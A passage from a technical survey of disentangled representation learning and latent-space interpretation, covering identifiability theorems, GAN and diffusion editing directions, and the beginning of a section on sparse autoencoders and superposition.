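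Locatello and colleagues accepted this possibility. They argued that researchers should state which biases they rely on, and that a bias in the model is useful only if the data match it. A preference for simple decoders, for example, helps only if the true factors give simple decoders. Experiments are needed to show whether existing methods have suitable biases.

### Testing 12,000 models

Locatello and colleagues compared six methods: the β-VAE, Burgess and colleagues' version with slowly rising capacity, FactorVAE, the β-TCVAE and two forms of DIP-VAE. They trained each at six regularisation strengths with 50 random seeds on seven data sets, for a total of 12,600 models. An extended version with an eighth data set brought the total above 14,000. Every model had ten latent coordinates and the same architecture and optimiser settings, so that differences in the scores came from the objective,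 its strength and the seed.

The data sets were dSprites, three harder versions of it and three collections of images of 3D objects. In the harder versions, the shapes had random colours, noisy backgrounds or backgrounds cut from Munch's painting *The Scream*. The study used MIG, DCI disentanglement, the scores of Higgins and of Kim and Mnih, modularity and the SAP score. Modularity measures whether each coordinate depends on at most one factor, and the SAP score measures how much better the best coordinate predicts a factor than the next best does. All the measures except modularity tended to rank models similarly, though only mildly so on several data sets.

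**Sampled codes and mean codes.** During training, a VAE's decoder receives codes sampled from the encoder's distribution, but researchers usually use the mean of that distribution as the representation. When Locatello and colleagues increased the regularisation strength, the total correlation of the sampled codes generally fell, while that of the mean codes generally rose. The mean codes did not follow this trend in DIP-VAE-I, the form of DIP-VAE that directly penalises the covariance of the means.

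A made-up example shows how both can happen. Suppose the means of two coordinates have variance 0.1 and a correlation of 0.9, and the encoder adds independent noise of variance 0.9 to each. The sampled codes then have variance 1 and a correlation of only 0.09, because the noise adds variance but no covariance. Under a Gaussian approximation, their total correlation is about 0.004 nats, compared with 0.83 nats for the means. The sampled codes are nearly independent, as the penalty encourages, but a person reading the means still sees two coordinates that largely repeat each other.

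The choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in the scores on average. Method and regularisation strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random seed. The score ranges of the six methods overlapped heavily, and a lucky run with a poor setting often beat an unlucky run with a good one. No method was consistently best. Locatello and colleagues had fixed the six strengths in advance, so a method might have done better with values they didn't try.

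**Choosing a model without labels.** Large differences between runs would matter less if researchers could recognise the good runs. Locatello and colleagues checked whether reconstruction error, the KL term, the ELBO or total correlation predicted the disentanglement scores, and found no clear pattern. They then tested how often settings that had scored well before matched or beat a randomly chosen model. The figure was 80.7% when the setting was chosen with the same measure on the same data set, which requires labels for that data set. It fell to 59.3% when the setting was chosen on a different data set, and to 54.9%, barely better than chance, when the measure was different too. Even with a good setting, researchers would still not know which seed to keep.

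This result bears most directly on interpretation. Someone who trains a β-VAE on unlabelled photographs to get readable coordinates might succeed, but they could not reliably confirm it using any of the quantities Locatello and colleagues tested. In the commentary, they mention a stability-based selection heuristic by Duan and colleagues as a possible way forward.

Bengio had expected separated factors to make new tasks quicker to learn. To test this, Locatello and colleagues trained simple classifiers to recover the true factors from each model's code, and divided the accuracy after 100 examples by the accuracy after 10,000. Models with higher disentanglement scores did not reliably have higher ratios. Locatello and colleagues advised caution about this negative result because few of their models were well disentangled. They did not test whether people find disentangled codes easier to interpret.

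### Adding an observed variable

Later theorems avoid the impossibility result by adding assumptions that rule out its rival models. The aim is identifiability, which holds when any two models that give the same distribution of data must have the same latent variables. In practice, researchers allow harmless differences, such as listing head angle before hair length or measuring hair length on another scale.

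*Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2019) adds an observed variable u, which could be a class label or simply the recording time of each data point. Its model, the identifiable VAE (iVAE), replaces the fixed prior p(z) with p(z|u). The factors are independent given u, but the distribution of each factor changes with u.

In a version of the example with two normal factors, the data come in two segments. In segment A both factors have variance 1, and in segment B the variance of z₁ is 4. After the 45° rotation, the coordinates in segment B each have variance 2.5 and a covariance of 1.5, so their correlation is 0.6. A model that requires independence within each segment can therefore rule out the rotated code.

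Not every change between segments settles which coordinates are right. If only the mean of z₁ changes in segment B, from 0 to 2, the rotated means become (1.41, 1.41), both variances remain 1 and the covariance remains zero, so the rotated code fits as well as the original. Khemakhem and colleagues prove the general result that no amount of data can undo the mixing when the factors are Gaussian and only their means depend on u.

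Their main theorem has four conditions. Two are technical requirements on the noise and the form of the prior. The third is that the decoder is injective, meaning that no two codes give the same noise-free output. The fourth is that u takes at least nk + 1 values that change the prior in sufficiently different ways, where n is the number of latent coordinates and k is the number of parameters per coordinate that depend on u. If there are ten coordinates and the mean and variance of each depend on u, then u must take at least 21 values.

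With unlimited data, these conditions determine the latent variables up to a rescaling of each coordinate and a linear map that may mix them. If k is at least 2 and the decoder and prior are smooth enough, the linear map only reorders the coordinates. Each learned coordinate then depends on only one true factor, which is what someone interpreting the latent code wants.

Khemakhem and colleagues tested the iVAE on simulated signals with five sources and 40 time segments. After they matched each learned coordinate with a source, the average correlation was above 95%. An ordinary VAE, a β-VAE and a β-TCVAE all failed to recover the sources. The researchers also used the iVAE on brain scans to infer which brain regions influence which, and compared the result with known anatomy. This comparison tests only whether the result is plausible, because nobody knows the true sources in such data. They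 also withdrew their claim that the theorem covers discrete observations after finding an error in that part of the proof.

### Training on pairs of related examples

Consecutive frames of a video usually show the same scene with only a few things changed. *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Locatello, Poole and colleagues, 2020) uses such pairs in place of an observed variable. In its model, one image is generated from factors z, and the other is generated from the same factors after k of them are redrawn, leaving a random subset S unchanged.

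A mixed code can be detected from pairs of images because more of its coordinates change between them. If the white square moves only sideways, one coordinate of the code (h, v) changes, while two coordinates change in both the rotated code and the warped code. A model that must keep one coordinate constant across each such pair can't use either mixed code.

The theorem assumes continuous, independent factors, a smooth and invertible decoder, unlimited data and a known, fixed k. It also requires that, for every factor, two randomly chosen pairs sometimes have that factor as the only one both keep fixed. Suppose images vary in colour, size and position. If some pairs keep colour and size fixed and others keep colour and position fixed, colour is the only factor common to both, so it can be identified from the data. If colour and size always change together or stay fixed together, there is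 no way to tell them apart. When the conditions hold, each learned coordinate corresponds to one true factor, up to reordering and a change of scale.

Locatello, Poole and colleagues admit that these assumptions may fail in practice, and their training method doesn't need to know k. For each pair of images, a β-VAE compares the two encoder distributions one coordinate at a time. It treats a coordinate as shared if the KL divergence between them is below the midpoint of the largest and smallest divergences for that pair. With divergences of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 5.0, the midpoint is 2.55, so the first three coordinates count as shared and the model averages their distributions across the two images. The method assumes that at least one factor stayed the same.

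They trained more than 15,000 models on five data sets, one of them photographs of a real robot arm, and reported that pairs were enough to learn disentangled codes reliably. *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning* (2021) reports that they picked models using only the reconstruction loss on the pairs, without factor labels. This addresses the problem that had prevented model selection in the 12,000-model study. However, they built the pairs from data sets with known factors, so they could ensure that the changes were sparse.

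Pairs of images don't always settle the coordinates, even when each pair is labelled with the one factor that differs. In *Challenges in Disentangling Independent Factors of Variation*, Szabó, Hu and colleagues (2017) proved that if the labels don't include how much the factor changed, two images with the same value of a factor can still get different features for it. They called this the reference ambiguity. For example, a code might measure a car's angle from a different starting point for each model of car. The theorem of Locatello, Poole and colleagues excludes such codes because the angle coordinate must be the same in any two images that share the angle, including pairs that show different cars.

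### Restricting the decoder

One can also keep the data unlabelled and limit how factors may affect the image. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer, 2026) requires the decoder to have an orthogonal Jacobian. The Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives of the output with respect to the code, and each column gives the change in every pixel when one coordinate increases slightly. Two columns are orthogonal if the products of their corresponding entries sum to zero, so that neither coordinate's effect on the image partly repeats the other's.

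This condition alone doesn't determine which coordinates are right. In the white-square images, with the edges blurred slightly so that derivatives exist, moving the square sideways and moving it up change the pixels in orthogonal ways. Moving the code along its two diagonals (h + v and h − v) does too, because the square's sides are equally long.

Simon and colleagues therefore add one of two conditions on the factors. Either the factors are independent and at most one is Gaussian, as in linear ICA, or every combination of factor values is possible. The second condition allows correlated factors. Altitude and temperature, for example, are correlated in nature, but they can vary separately, as in a heated room on a mountain. Under either condition, the factors are identifiable up to order and a separate change of scale for each, provided that the decoder is smooth and invertible and the factors'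 interactions meet one further technical condition.

In the square example, only the unmixed code meets both requirements. The rotated code (h + v, h − v) has orthogonal effects, but not every combination of its coordinates is possible, because the first can reach its maximum only when the second is zero. The warped code allows every combination, but its effects aren't orthogonal. At (0.76, 0.76), its two coordinates move the square in directions about 117° apart instead of 90°.

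Simon and colleagues present their result as a challenge to the view that unsupervised disentanglement is impossible. They show that one particular restriction on decoders is enough to make it possible. This is consistent with the theorem of Locatello and colleagues, which allows any decoder.

They tested it with 720 normalising flows, which are invertible generative networks, on simulated data with three, six or nine factors. Flows trained with a penalty for non-orthogonal Jacobians often recovered the factors almost perfectly. Flows without the penalty fitted the data equally well but didn't recover the factors. The results were similar for independent and dependent factors.

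Simon and colleagues also studied why VAEs sometimes succeed. An ordinary VAE's encoder adds independent noise to each coordinate, which pushes the decoder towards an orthogonal Jacobian. They replaced this encoder distribution with a more flexible one that removes the pressure, and kept the rest of the β-VAE. The average DCI score fell from 0.53 to 0.18 on 3DShapes, a set of rendered 3D objects. On dSprites it fell from 0.19 to 0.10, though the two groups' scores overlapped across the ten seeds. This suggests that the β-VAE succeeds partly because of the form of its encoder, which most accounts of disentanglement had treated as a convenience.

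Other researchers assume a sparse Jacobian instead, in which each factor affects only some of the observed variables. A coordinate that mixes two factors would affect everything that either factor affects, so this assumption favours coordinates that don't mix factors. *Beyond ICA* (Wu, 2026), a survey of this literature, reports that such results generally need smooth and invertible decoders.

The network's architecture can impose a further restriction. A network with ReLU activations, which set negative values to zero, computes a piecewise-affine function, made up of finitely many pieces that are each linear apart from a constant shift. The warp in the impossibility proof is curved, so a decoder of this kind can't in general compensate for it. *Identifiability of deep generative models without auxiliary information* (Kivva, Rajendran and colleagues, 2022) uses this restriction to prove identifiability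 without an observed auxiliary variable or independent factors. It assumes that the prior is a mixture of Gaussians, but the number of components can be unknown.

The weaker versions of their theorem determine the latent variables only up to an affine map (a linear map plus a shift), so (h, v) and (h + v, h − v) count as the same answer. The 45° rotation therefore remains possible for a plain VAE with a standard normal prior. With further conditions on the mixture, Kivva and colleagues reduce the ambiguity to reordering, scaling and shifting.

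As Wu describes it, the theorem of Kivva and colleagues requires the decoder to be injective, at least in part of the space. Wu's theorem instead requires that no affine change of coordinates maps the Gaussian mixture onto itself. This excludes a single Gaussian, because every rotation about its centre leaves a standard normal unchanged. The theorem also requires that each affine piece of the decoder have a boundary in the space of observations where it alone starts or stops contributing, and that no two combinations of a piece and a mixture component produce the same Gaussian. If the coordinates are also independent within each component, only their order, scale and shift remain ambiguous. The theorem assumes as many latent coordinates as observed variables, so it doesn't directly cover a ten-number code for a 4,096-pixel image.

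### Which assumptions one can check on real data

All these theorems assume that the process that produced the data has certain properties. Researchers can inspect the data and the trained network but not that process, so no one can confirm the assumptions.

| Result | What a researcher can check | What remains an assumption |
|---|---|---|
| iVAE, Khemakhem and colleagues | how many values u takes; whether the learned coordinates are independent for each value | the true factors are independent given u, and u changes their distributions in enough ways |
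| Pairs, Locatello and colleagues | how many learned coordinates change within a pair | only some true factors changed, and every factor can be singled out |
| Orthogonal Jacobian, Simon and colleagues | whether the learned decoder's effects are orthogonal | the true factors have orthogonal effects, and are independent or occur in every combination |
| Piecewise-affine decoder, Kivva and colleagues and Wu | whether the network is piecewise affine, which its design settles | the true process is piecewise affine, with latent variables from a Gaussian mixture |

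Checks on the trained network can count against the assumptions but can't prove them. If the learned coordinates of an iVAE are strongly dependent for some value of u, either training went wrong or the model doesn't suit the data. Even if they are independent, the true factors could still be different. Wu makes a similar distinction among three conditions. The condition that no two combinations produce the same Gaussian applies to the fitted model as well as the true process, while the other two concern only the true process.

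Researchers have more control over pairs than over the other conditions because they can decide how to collect them. Someone filming a robot arm can move one joint at a time and know that the others stayed still. Researchers have no such control over photographs from the internet. Even the requirement that every combination of factors be possible is hard to test on such photographs, because researchers can look for missing combinations only among properties that somebody has labelled.

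## The view that meaning is found after training, in units and directions

Many researchers leave the training objective unchanged. They take a generator that already makes good images and search it for parts that people can name. These parts need not be latent coordinates. In the white-square example, the direction (1, 1) in the mixed code (h + v, h − v) moves the square sideways, so anyone who finds it can control the square's horizontal position without retraining the model.

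In 2009, before GANs existed, Dumitru Erhan and colleagues looked for the input that most strongly activates a chosen unit in networks trained without labels. In *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks*, Radford, Metz and Chintala (2015) looked for meaning in both the units and directions of a GAN.

### Arithmetic on noise vectors

Radford and colleagues trained convolutional GANs, which they called DCGANs, on photographs of bedrooms and faces. The generator makes each image from a noise vector z of 100 numbers. The researchers picked out generated faces that shared a property, then added and subtracted their vectors. For example, they took the vector for smiling women, subtracted the one for women with a neutral expression and added the one for men with a neutral expression. The generator produced images of smiling men from the result.

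The arithmetic was unstable with one face per group but worked consistently with the average of three faces' vectors. This is probably because the vector of a smiling woman also sets her hair, the lighting and the background, and these accidental differences remain after the subtraction. If they are independent from face to face, averaging three vectors shrinks them by a factor of about 1.7 (the square root of 3) but keeps the smile, which all three faces share.

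In another experiment, Radford and colleagues tried to remove windows from generated bedrooms. They drew 52 boxes around windows in 150 images and fitted a simple classifier to predict, from the feature maps of one late layer, whether a position lay inside a window. They then switched off all 200 feature maps that made the classifier more likely to predict a window. After that, the generator produced bedrooms mostly without windows, with other objects in their place. This suggests that the generator handles windows separately enough for them to be removed, although 200 feature maps is a large number for one type of object.

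### Finding the units that draw an object

In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) turned this kind of experiment into a measurement. They studied Progressive GANs, which produce larger and more realistic images than DCGAN. Each network was trained on one type of scene, such as living rooms or churches. A generator layer in their examples usually has 512 units. Each unit is a feature map, a small grid of numbers in which each position corresponds to a region of the image.

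To find out whether a unit matches an object, they took three steps:

1. They generated images and ran a segmentation network on them, which assigns each pixel to a class such as "sofa" or "window". It had learned 336 object classes from labelled photographs.
2. They enlarged the unit's feature map to the size of the image and marked every pixel where it exceeded a threshold. They chose the threshold for each unit and class, using separate images, so that the marked area was as informative as possible about where the object was.
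3. They divided the number of pixels in both the marked area and the object by the number in either one. This ratio is the intersection over union (IoU), and they measured it over 1,000 images.

If a unit marks 300 pixels, a table covers 400 and the two areas share 200, the IoU is 200/500, or 0.4. Each unit gets the label of the class it matches best. One of the clearest units, in a generator of dining rooms, matched tables of different colours and materials, seen from different viewpoints, with an IoU of 0.34. Bau and colleagues counted a unit as a match only if its IoU was above 0.05 and its pixel accuracy was above 75%. The IoU requirement is low, since two areas of 400 pixels each would meet it if they shared only 39 pixels.

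In a generator of living rooms, the first layer had almost no units that matched objects. Many units in layers 4 to 7 matched objects or their parts, and units in layer 10 and beyond matched materials, edges and colours. To check the automatic labels, Bau and colleagues showed people the image regions where each of the 512 units in layer 4 was most active and asked for a word or two. For 201 units, at least half of the answers agreed. The automatic method gave confident labels to 154 of these, and most raters accepted 149 of the 154 labels. The labels are therefore fairly reliable where they exist, but for about three fifths of the units, fewer than half of the answers agreed.

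A unit's activation can overlap with an object without helping to generate it, so Bau and colleagues also switched sets of units off, by setting their feature maps to zero, or on, by setting them to the average value they have where the object is present. They then used the segmentation network to count the object's pixels. The average causal effect is the share of the image that the object covers with the units on, minus its share with them off, divided by its normal share. If trees normally cover 10% of the image, but 14% with the units on and 2% with them off, the effect is (0.14 − 0.02)/0.10 = 1.2.

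Objects usually depend on several units, and there are too many possible sets of units to test them all. The researchers therefore gave each unit a weight between 0 and 1, adjusted the weights to maximize the causal effect while penalizing large weights, and kept the 20 units with the largest weights.

In conference rooms, switching off 20 units removed most of the pixels showing people, curtains or windows. Tables and chairs became smaller and sparser but rarely disappeared. Windows were much harder to remove from bedrooms than from conference rooms. Bau and colleagues suggest that this depends on how often the training photographs show that type of room without the object. Nearly every conference room has chairs, so the generator may never have learned to draw one without them.

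They also switched on 20 door units at single positions in images of churches. Doors appeared on buildings, with a size, orientation and material that suited the wall, but not in the sky or on trees, so a unit's effect depends on what else is in the picture. They traced the change through later layers and found that it had less effect near trees and sky, but could not explain how those layers suppress it.

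The same method can repair images. A person looked at the images that activated units most strongly and, in about ten minutes, found 20 units associated with visible defects. Switching these units off lowered the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), a measure of how much generated images differ statistically from real ones, from 43.16 to 27.14, while switching off 20 random units gave an FID of 43.17. Human judges preferred the repaired image 72.4% of the time, compared with 49.9% for the random units. Bau and colleagues measured the FID on images that strongly activated the defective units, so the gain for ordinary images is probably smaller. The comparison with random units is strong evidence that the 20 units caused the defects.

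### A direction from labelled examples

Some properties, such as a person's age, affect most of the image, so one would expect them to correspond to a direction in latent space rather than a few units in one place. Editing such a property means replacing the latent vector z with z + αn, where n is a direction of length 1 and α sets how far to move. Finding n is difficult because the standard normal distribution of z is the same in every direction.

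Shen, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing*, used labels to find a direction for each attribute. They generated 500,000 faces with a Progressive GAN whose z has 512 numbers. A classifier trained on labelled photographs scored each face for pose, smile, age, gender and glasses. For each attribute, they fitted a flat boundary in latent space between the 10,000 highest-scoring faces and the 10,000 lowest-scoring ones. The direction n is perpendicular to this boundary. They named the method InterFaceGAN.

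The boundaries correctly classified at least 95.6% of held-out faces with clear scores. On the 480,000 faces left after fitting and validation, accuracy ranged from 75.3% for age to 90.3% for pose. The boundaries are therefore good approximations for typical faces and rougher ones for ambiguous faces, which the classifier itself may also get wrong.

Moving z along n changed the chosen attribute smoothly, within limits. Fewer than one random z in a million lies more than 5 units from a given boundary, and when Shen and colleagues moved z much further than that, the face no longer looked like the same person. This is like moving the white square out of the frame, a case the decoder's training examples did not cover.

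Several directions turned out to be related. The cosine between the age and gender directions was 0.49, so moving 2 units along the age direction also moves about 1 unit along the gender direction, and women's faces tended to become male as they aged. Shen and colleagues corrected this by subtracting the overlap:

n′ = n₁ − (n₁ · n₂) n₂

Here n₁ is the age direction and n₂ the gender direction. The new direction is perpendicular to n₂ and about 87% as long as n₁. Moving along it can make a face older while barely changing its apparent gender. The paper attributes the original overlap between the age and gender directions to the training photographs, in which older people are more often men and more often wear glasses.

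### Why StyleGAN's intermediate space is easier to edit

*A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Karras, Laine and Aila, 2018) introduced StyleGAN, in which a separate network of eight layers turns z into another vector, w, also with 512 numbers. The layers that draw the image receive w instead of z, and each uses it to adjust the strength of its feature maps. Researchers call the space of z vectors Z and the space of w vectors W.

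The paper explains the difference with an example in which faces vary in masculinity and hair length, and the training photographs include no men with long hair. Z has a fixed distribution, so the generator will receive vectors from every part of it. If one coordinate set masculinity and the other hair length, one corner of Z would produce men with long hair, and the discriminator would classify these images as fake. Training therefore bends the relationship between z and the image until that combination disappears, and moving along a straight line in Z no longer changes one property alone. W has no prescribed distribution, so the mapping network can leave the corner for men with long hair empty, and a straight line in W can still change one property alone. Karras and colleagues expect training to favour this because it should be easier to generate realistic images from a code that does not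 mix properties.

Their measurements support the explanation. In one test, they fitted a flat boundary for each of 40 facial attributes and calculated how much uncertainty about the attribute remained once they knew which side of the boundary a point was on. They combined the results into a score, where 1 means perfect separation and higher scores are worse. Z scored 10.78 in a conventional generator, and W scored 3.79 in StyleGAN. When they added a mapping network to the conventional generator, its W scored 6.52 while its Z rose to 170.29. An intermediate space therefore provides much of the benefit, even without the rest of StyleGAN's design.

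Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020), in *StyleSpace Analysis*, found that the difference persists one step further into the network, in the numbers that each layer of StyleGAN2, a later version, computes from w. Each number controls one feature map, and together they form a space that they call S. Wu and colleagues used classifiers to label 31 attributes in generated faces, and computed DCI disentanglement scores of 0.31 for Z, 0.54 for W and 0.75 for S.

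Single coordinates of S are often easy to interpret. Of the 6,048 that control feature maps inside the generator, 1,871 affected mainly one region of a face image, most often clothes or hair. For the ear, different coordinates changed whether it was visible, its shape, and whether it had an earring. Wu and colleagues explain the difference from w by the fact that one coordinate of w changes the strength of every feature map in a layer, while one coordinate of S changes only one. But of the ten most localised coordinates for each region, between four and ten changed something they judged meaningful.

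### Directions without labels

InterFaceGAN can only find attributes for which somebody has a classifier. In *GANSpace*, Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues (2020) instead drew a million random z vectors, converted them to w vectors with StyleGAN's mapping network and applied principal component analysis to the w vectors. Applying it to the z vectors would give nothing useful, because they vary equally in every direction. BigGAN, another generator, has no W, so they applied the analysis to the activations of its first layer and used regression to find the corresponding directions in z.

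One experiment fixed the first eight principal coordinates of a cat image generator and randomised the other 504. The pose and camera angle stayed roughly constant while the cat's appearance and the background changed. Randomising only the first eight changed the pose and camera angle but kept the appearance and background roughly constant. Repeating the test with eight random directions produced no such division. The principal components therefore capture structure in the generator that arbitrary directions miss.

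The principal coordinates for faces were nearly independent. Any two shared at most 0.3 bits of mutual information, compared with an entropy of around 7 to 9 bits for each. But the second component changed head rotation and gender together, which fits the result of Locatello and colleagues that independence does not identify the readable coordinates. Härkönen and colleagues separated the two effects by applying the component only to the first three layers. This left a fairly pure rotation, since StyleGAN's early layers control pose and overall shape.

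Shen and Zhou (2020), in *Closed-Form Factorization of Latent Semantics in GANs*, found latent directions using only the generator's weights, without labels or samples. A generator usually begins with a linear step, y = Az + b. Moving z by α along a unit vector n changes y by αAn, regardless of z. If An is zero, the move has no effect on the image, so Shen and Zhou looked for directions that make An as long as possible. These are the eigenvectors of AᵀA with the largest eigenvalues.

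For example, suppose A has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). AᵀA then has the rows (5, 4) and (4, 5). Its eigenvectors are (1, 1)/√2, with eigenvalue 9, and (1, −1)/√2, with eigenvalue 1. Moving one unit along the first changes y by 3, and moving one unit along the second changes it by 1. Moving one unit along either original coordinate changes y by about 2.24, which combines both effects. Shen and Zhou call the method SeFa, and the computation takes less than a second per model. In StyleGAN they apply it to the weights that turn w into the adjustments for each layer.

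*OptGAN* (2022) points out that SeFa is approximately principal component analysis of the weights, while GANSpace applies it to latent vectors. Shen and Zhou asked people which method better changed a chosen attribute of StyleGAN faces. People preferred SeFa in 59% of cases and GANSpace in 41%. SeFa also came close to the supervised InterFaceGAN on some attributes. Moving along SeFa's pose direction changed a classifier's pose score by 0.51, compared with 0.53 for InterFaceGAN's. For gender, the changes were 0.55 and 0.59.

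### Chest scans

Labeling medical images usually requires a specialist's time, so a search without labels would be especially useful there. Schön, Selvan and Petersen (2022), in *Interpreting Latent Spaces of Generative Models for Medical Images using Unsupervised Methods*, trained a GAN and a VAE, each with 32 latent coordinates, on 246,016 slices from the chest CT scans of 1,010 patients. They set the VAE's β to 0.01 to get better reconstructions, instead of using the high β meant to separate factors.

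They found directions with a method by Andrey Voynov and Artem Babenko, which trains a table of directions together with a second network. The procedure picks a random code, moves it along one of the directions by a random amount and decodes it before and after the move. The second network takes both images and predicts the direction and the distance. Training adjusts the table and the network to improve these predictions, which favours directions whose effects are distinct from one another and consistent across images.

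Schön and colleagues tried tables of 32 and 100 directions. The same eight interpretable directions appeared in every version, though sometimes mixed with other changes. The eight were the width, height, size, rotation, thickness and vertical position of the body, breast size, and the position of the slice along the body. The slice-position direction appeared even though the models had trained on separate flat slices, with nothing to indicate which were neighbours. All eight appeared in both the GAN and the VAE, which makes it less likely that they were an accident of one model. They describe the patient's build and position, but none corresponds to a disease.

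The second network picked the correct one of 100 directions in the VAE in 98 to 99% of cases. Most of the 100 had no clear meaning, so this accuracy is weak evidence that a person could interpret a direction. The first author named the directions by watching animations. The paper acknowledges that he had no formal training in reading medical images and that a more experienced evaluator might have found more interesting directions.

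### The bottleneck of a diffusion model

The noise that a diffusion model starts from is a poor place to search for directions. For a 256 × 256 colour image, the noise has 196,608 numbers, while StyleGAN's z has 512. The noise distribution is the same in every direction, and the model has no mapping network to transform it into a more convenient space. A change to the noise also passes through every denoising step before it reaches the final image.

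In *Diffusion Models Already Have a Semantic Latent Space* (2023), Mingi Kwon, Jaeseok Jeong and Youngjung Uh proposed looking inside the denoising network instead. This network is usually a U-Net, which shrinks its feature maps layer by layer and then enlarges them. The activations of the smallest layer, the bottleneck in the middle, form a vector hₜ at step t, and Kwon and colleagues call the space of these vectors h-space. Unlike an autoencoder's code, hₜ does not contain everything the model needs, because a U-Net also has connections that skip the bottleneck.

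Changing hₜ by some amount Δh changes the network's prediction of the noise, but the obvious way to use the new prediction has almost no effect. Without fresh noise, each denoising step computes

xₜ₋₁ = √ᾱₜ₋₁ · Pₜ + Dₜ

Pₜ is the current estimate of the finished image, and Dₜ puts back enough of the predicted noise for the next step. Both depend on the predicted noise ε, since Pₜ = (xₜ − √(1 − ᾱₜ)·ε)/√ᾱₜ and Dₜ = √(1 − ᾱₜ₋₁)·ε. Suppose ᾱₜ is 0.50, ᾱₜ₋₁ is 0.51 and the edit changes ε by δ. The Pₜ term in xₜ₋₁ changes by −0.714δ and Dₜ changes by +0.700δ, so xₜ₋₁ changes by only −0.014δ. Kwon and colleagues use the edited prediction in Pₜ and the original one in Dₜ, which makes the change about fifty times larger. They call this the asymmetric reverse process, or Asyrp.

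*GeoNaviDiff* (2026), which aims to transfer disentangled controls to diffusion features, describes the full procedure. To edit a real photograph, one first runs the deterministic sampler backwards to find the noise that leads to it. Generation then starts from this noise and has three stages:

1. In the early steps, where the image is still mostly noise, the sampler uses the edited hₜ for Pₜ and the original hₜ for Dₜ.
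2. In the middle steps, it uses the original hₜ for both.
3. In the last steps, it also adds fresh noise.

The edit comes early because that is when the model forms the high-level content of the picture, as *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in h-space of Pre-trained Diffusion Models* (2023) explains.

DCGAN's vector arithmetic also works in h-space. *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (2023) makes a face smile by adding a difference vector to the bottleneck activations. According to the paper, h-space determines most of an image's high-level content but does not specify the image completely. Interpreting only h-space could therefore miss what the rest of the network contributes.

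*Unsupervised Discovery of Semantic Latent Directions in Diffusion Models* (Park, Kwon and colleagues, 2023) used h-space to find directions in the noisy image xₜ. It measured the size of a change to xₜ by how far the change moved hₜ, so a change that altered few pixels could count as large. This resembles SeFa's search for the directions that most affect the generator's first layer, except that the directions found can differ between images and between denoising steps.

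Researchers still disagree about which latent space is best for a diffusion model. *ColorwAI* (2024), a study of colour design for textiles, described the existence of a suitable one as still under discussion. *Exploring the latent space of diffusion models directly through singular value decomposition* (2025) analyses the latent space itself, using a standard method that splits a matrix into perpendicular directions ranked by strength. *Through Van Gogh's Eyes* (2026) uses h-space to transfer an artist's style in a model that denoises an autoencoder's codes. Its images clustered by artist in h-space, and the clusters stayed separate as the noise increased. This is evidence that h-space contains information about style, but it doesn't establish that moving from one cluster to another changes only the style.

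### What names and searches leave out

People usually have to name the directions that an unlabelled search returns. GANSpace comes with sliders for this, and a user moves one, watches the image and types a name. The name may fit only the images that the user tried. Härkönen and colleagues found that a BigGAN direction that makes images bluer could mean winter for one class and night for another. Names can also depend on how many examples a person sees. Bau and colleagues describe a unit that people called "sofa" after seeing the 20 images that activated it most, while the automatic method, which used 1,000 images, showed that it marked ceilings more often.

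Edits also change other attributes that occur together with the intended one in the training photographs. Härkönen and colleagues found that making a car sportier tended to put it on an open road, and that turning a dog's head often opened its mouth. InterFaceGAN has the same problem despite using labels. In the tests by Shen and Zhou, moving along its glasses direction raised the classifier's score for glasses by 0.24 and its score for being male by 0.37. Subtracting the overlap between directions does not always help. Shen and colleagues found an age direction in StyleGAN's W that also added glasses, although it was almost perpendicular to the glasses direction and so had almost no overlap to subtract.

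This is a fault for someone who wants to change only the car, but anyone studying what the generator has learned from its photographs may find the road just as informative, because it reveals an association in the data that nobody had listed. Härkönen and colleagues also found combinations that the generator would not produce. Their direction for wrinkles aged adult faces but barely changed a child's, and their direction for make-up had little effect on men. Such gaps can expose biases that would be hard to find by looking at random samples.

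Each method can also miss things that the generator represents. SeFa ranks directions by how much change they cause, and on a Progressive GAN its supposed glasses direction was the same as its gender direction. Shen and Zhou explain that glasses change too little of the image to rank highly. InterFaceGAN found a glasses direction in the same type of model because it had labels for glasses. However, it works with yes-or-no attributes, so it does not suit a property such as hairstyle, for which SeFa found several directions. GAN Dissection can only use classes that its segmentation network recognises. One unit consistently responded to white bars at the top and bottom of the image, which people identified at once, but the method had no label for them.

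Most of these searches also assume that a property corresponds to a straight line in some space. The example of the missing long-haired men gives a reason to doubt this for Z, where the line may have to bend. GANSpace and SeFa also require their directions to be perpendicular, and on the chest scans Schön and colleagues got directions that were more mixed with that requirement than without it. So when a search finds no direction for a property, the property may still be present but follow a curve or overlap with another one.

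## Sparse autoencoders trained to read other networks

When several properties overlap inside a network, a single unit can respond to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to name. Such units are called polysemantic, and language models, which learn to predict the next word of a text, have many of them. A common remedy is to train a second network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), on the activations of the first. The SAE's code is long, but only a few entries are active at once, and researchers hope that each entry will have one meaning.

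### Superposition

In this literature, a feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as the colour red or a dog's snout. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), written mostly by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, examines why features and units often don't match one to one. It attributes this to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. The directions that represent the features then have to overlap, and most features can't have a unit to themselves.

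They demonstrated this in tiny autoencoders trained on artificial data, where they knew every feature. The input f is a list of feature values, many of which are zero at any one time. The network compresses it to a shorter vector h and then reconstructs it:

h = Wf

f′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of the matrix W is the direction that stores feature i, and b is a list of constants.

One setting had five features of different importance and only two numbers in h. When the features were active most of the time, the network stored the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and dropped the other three, much as principal component analysis would. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, the network stored four features as two pairs, with the two features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

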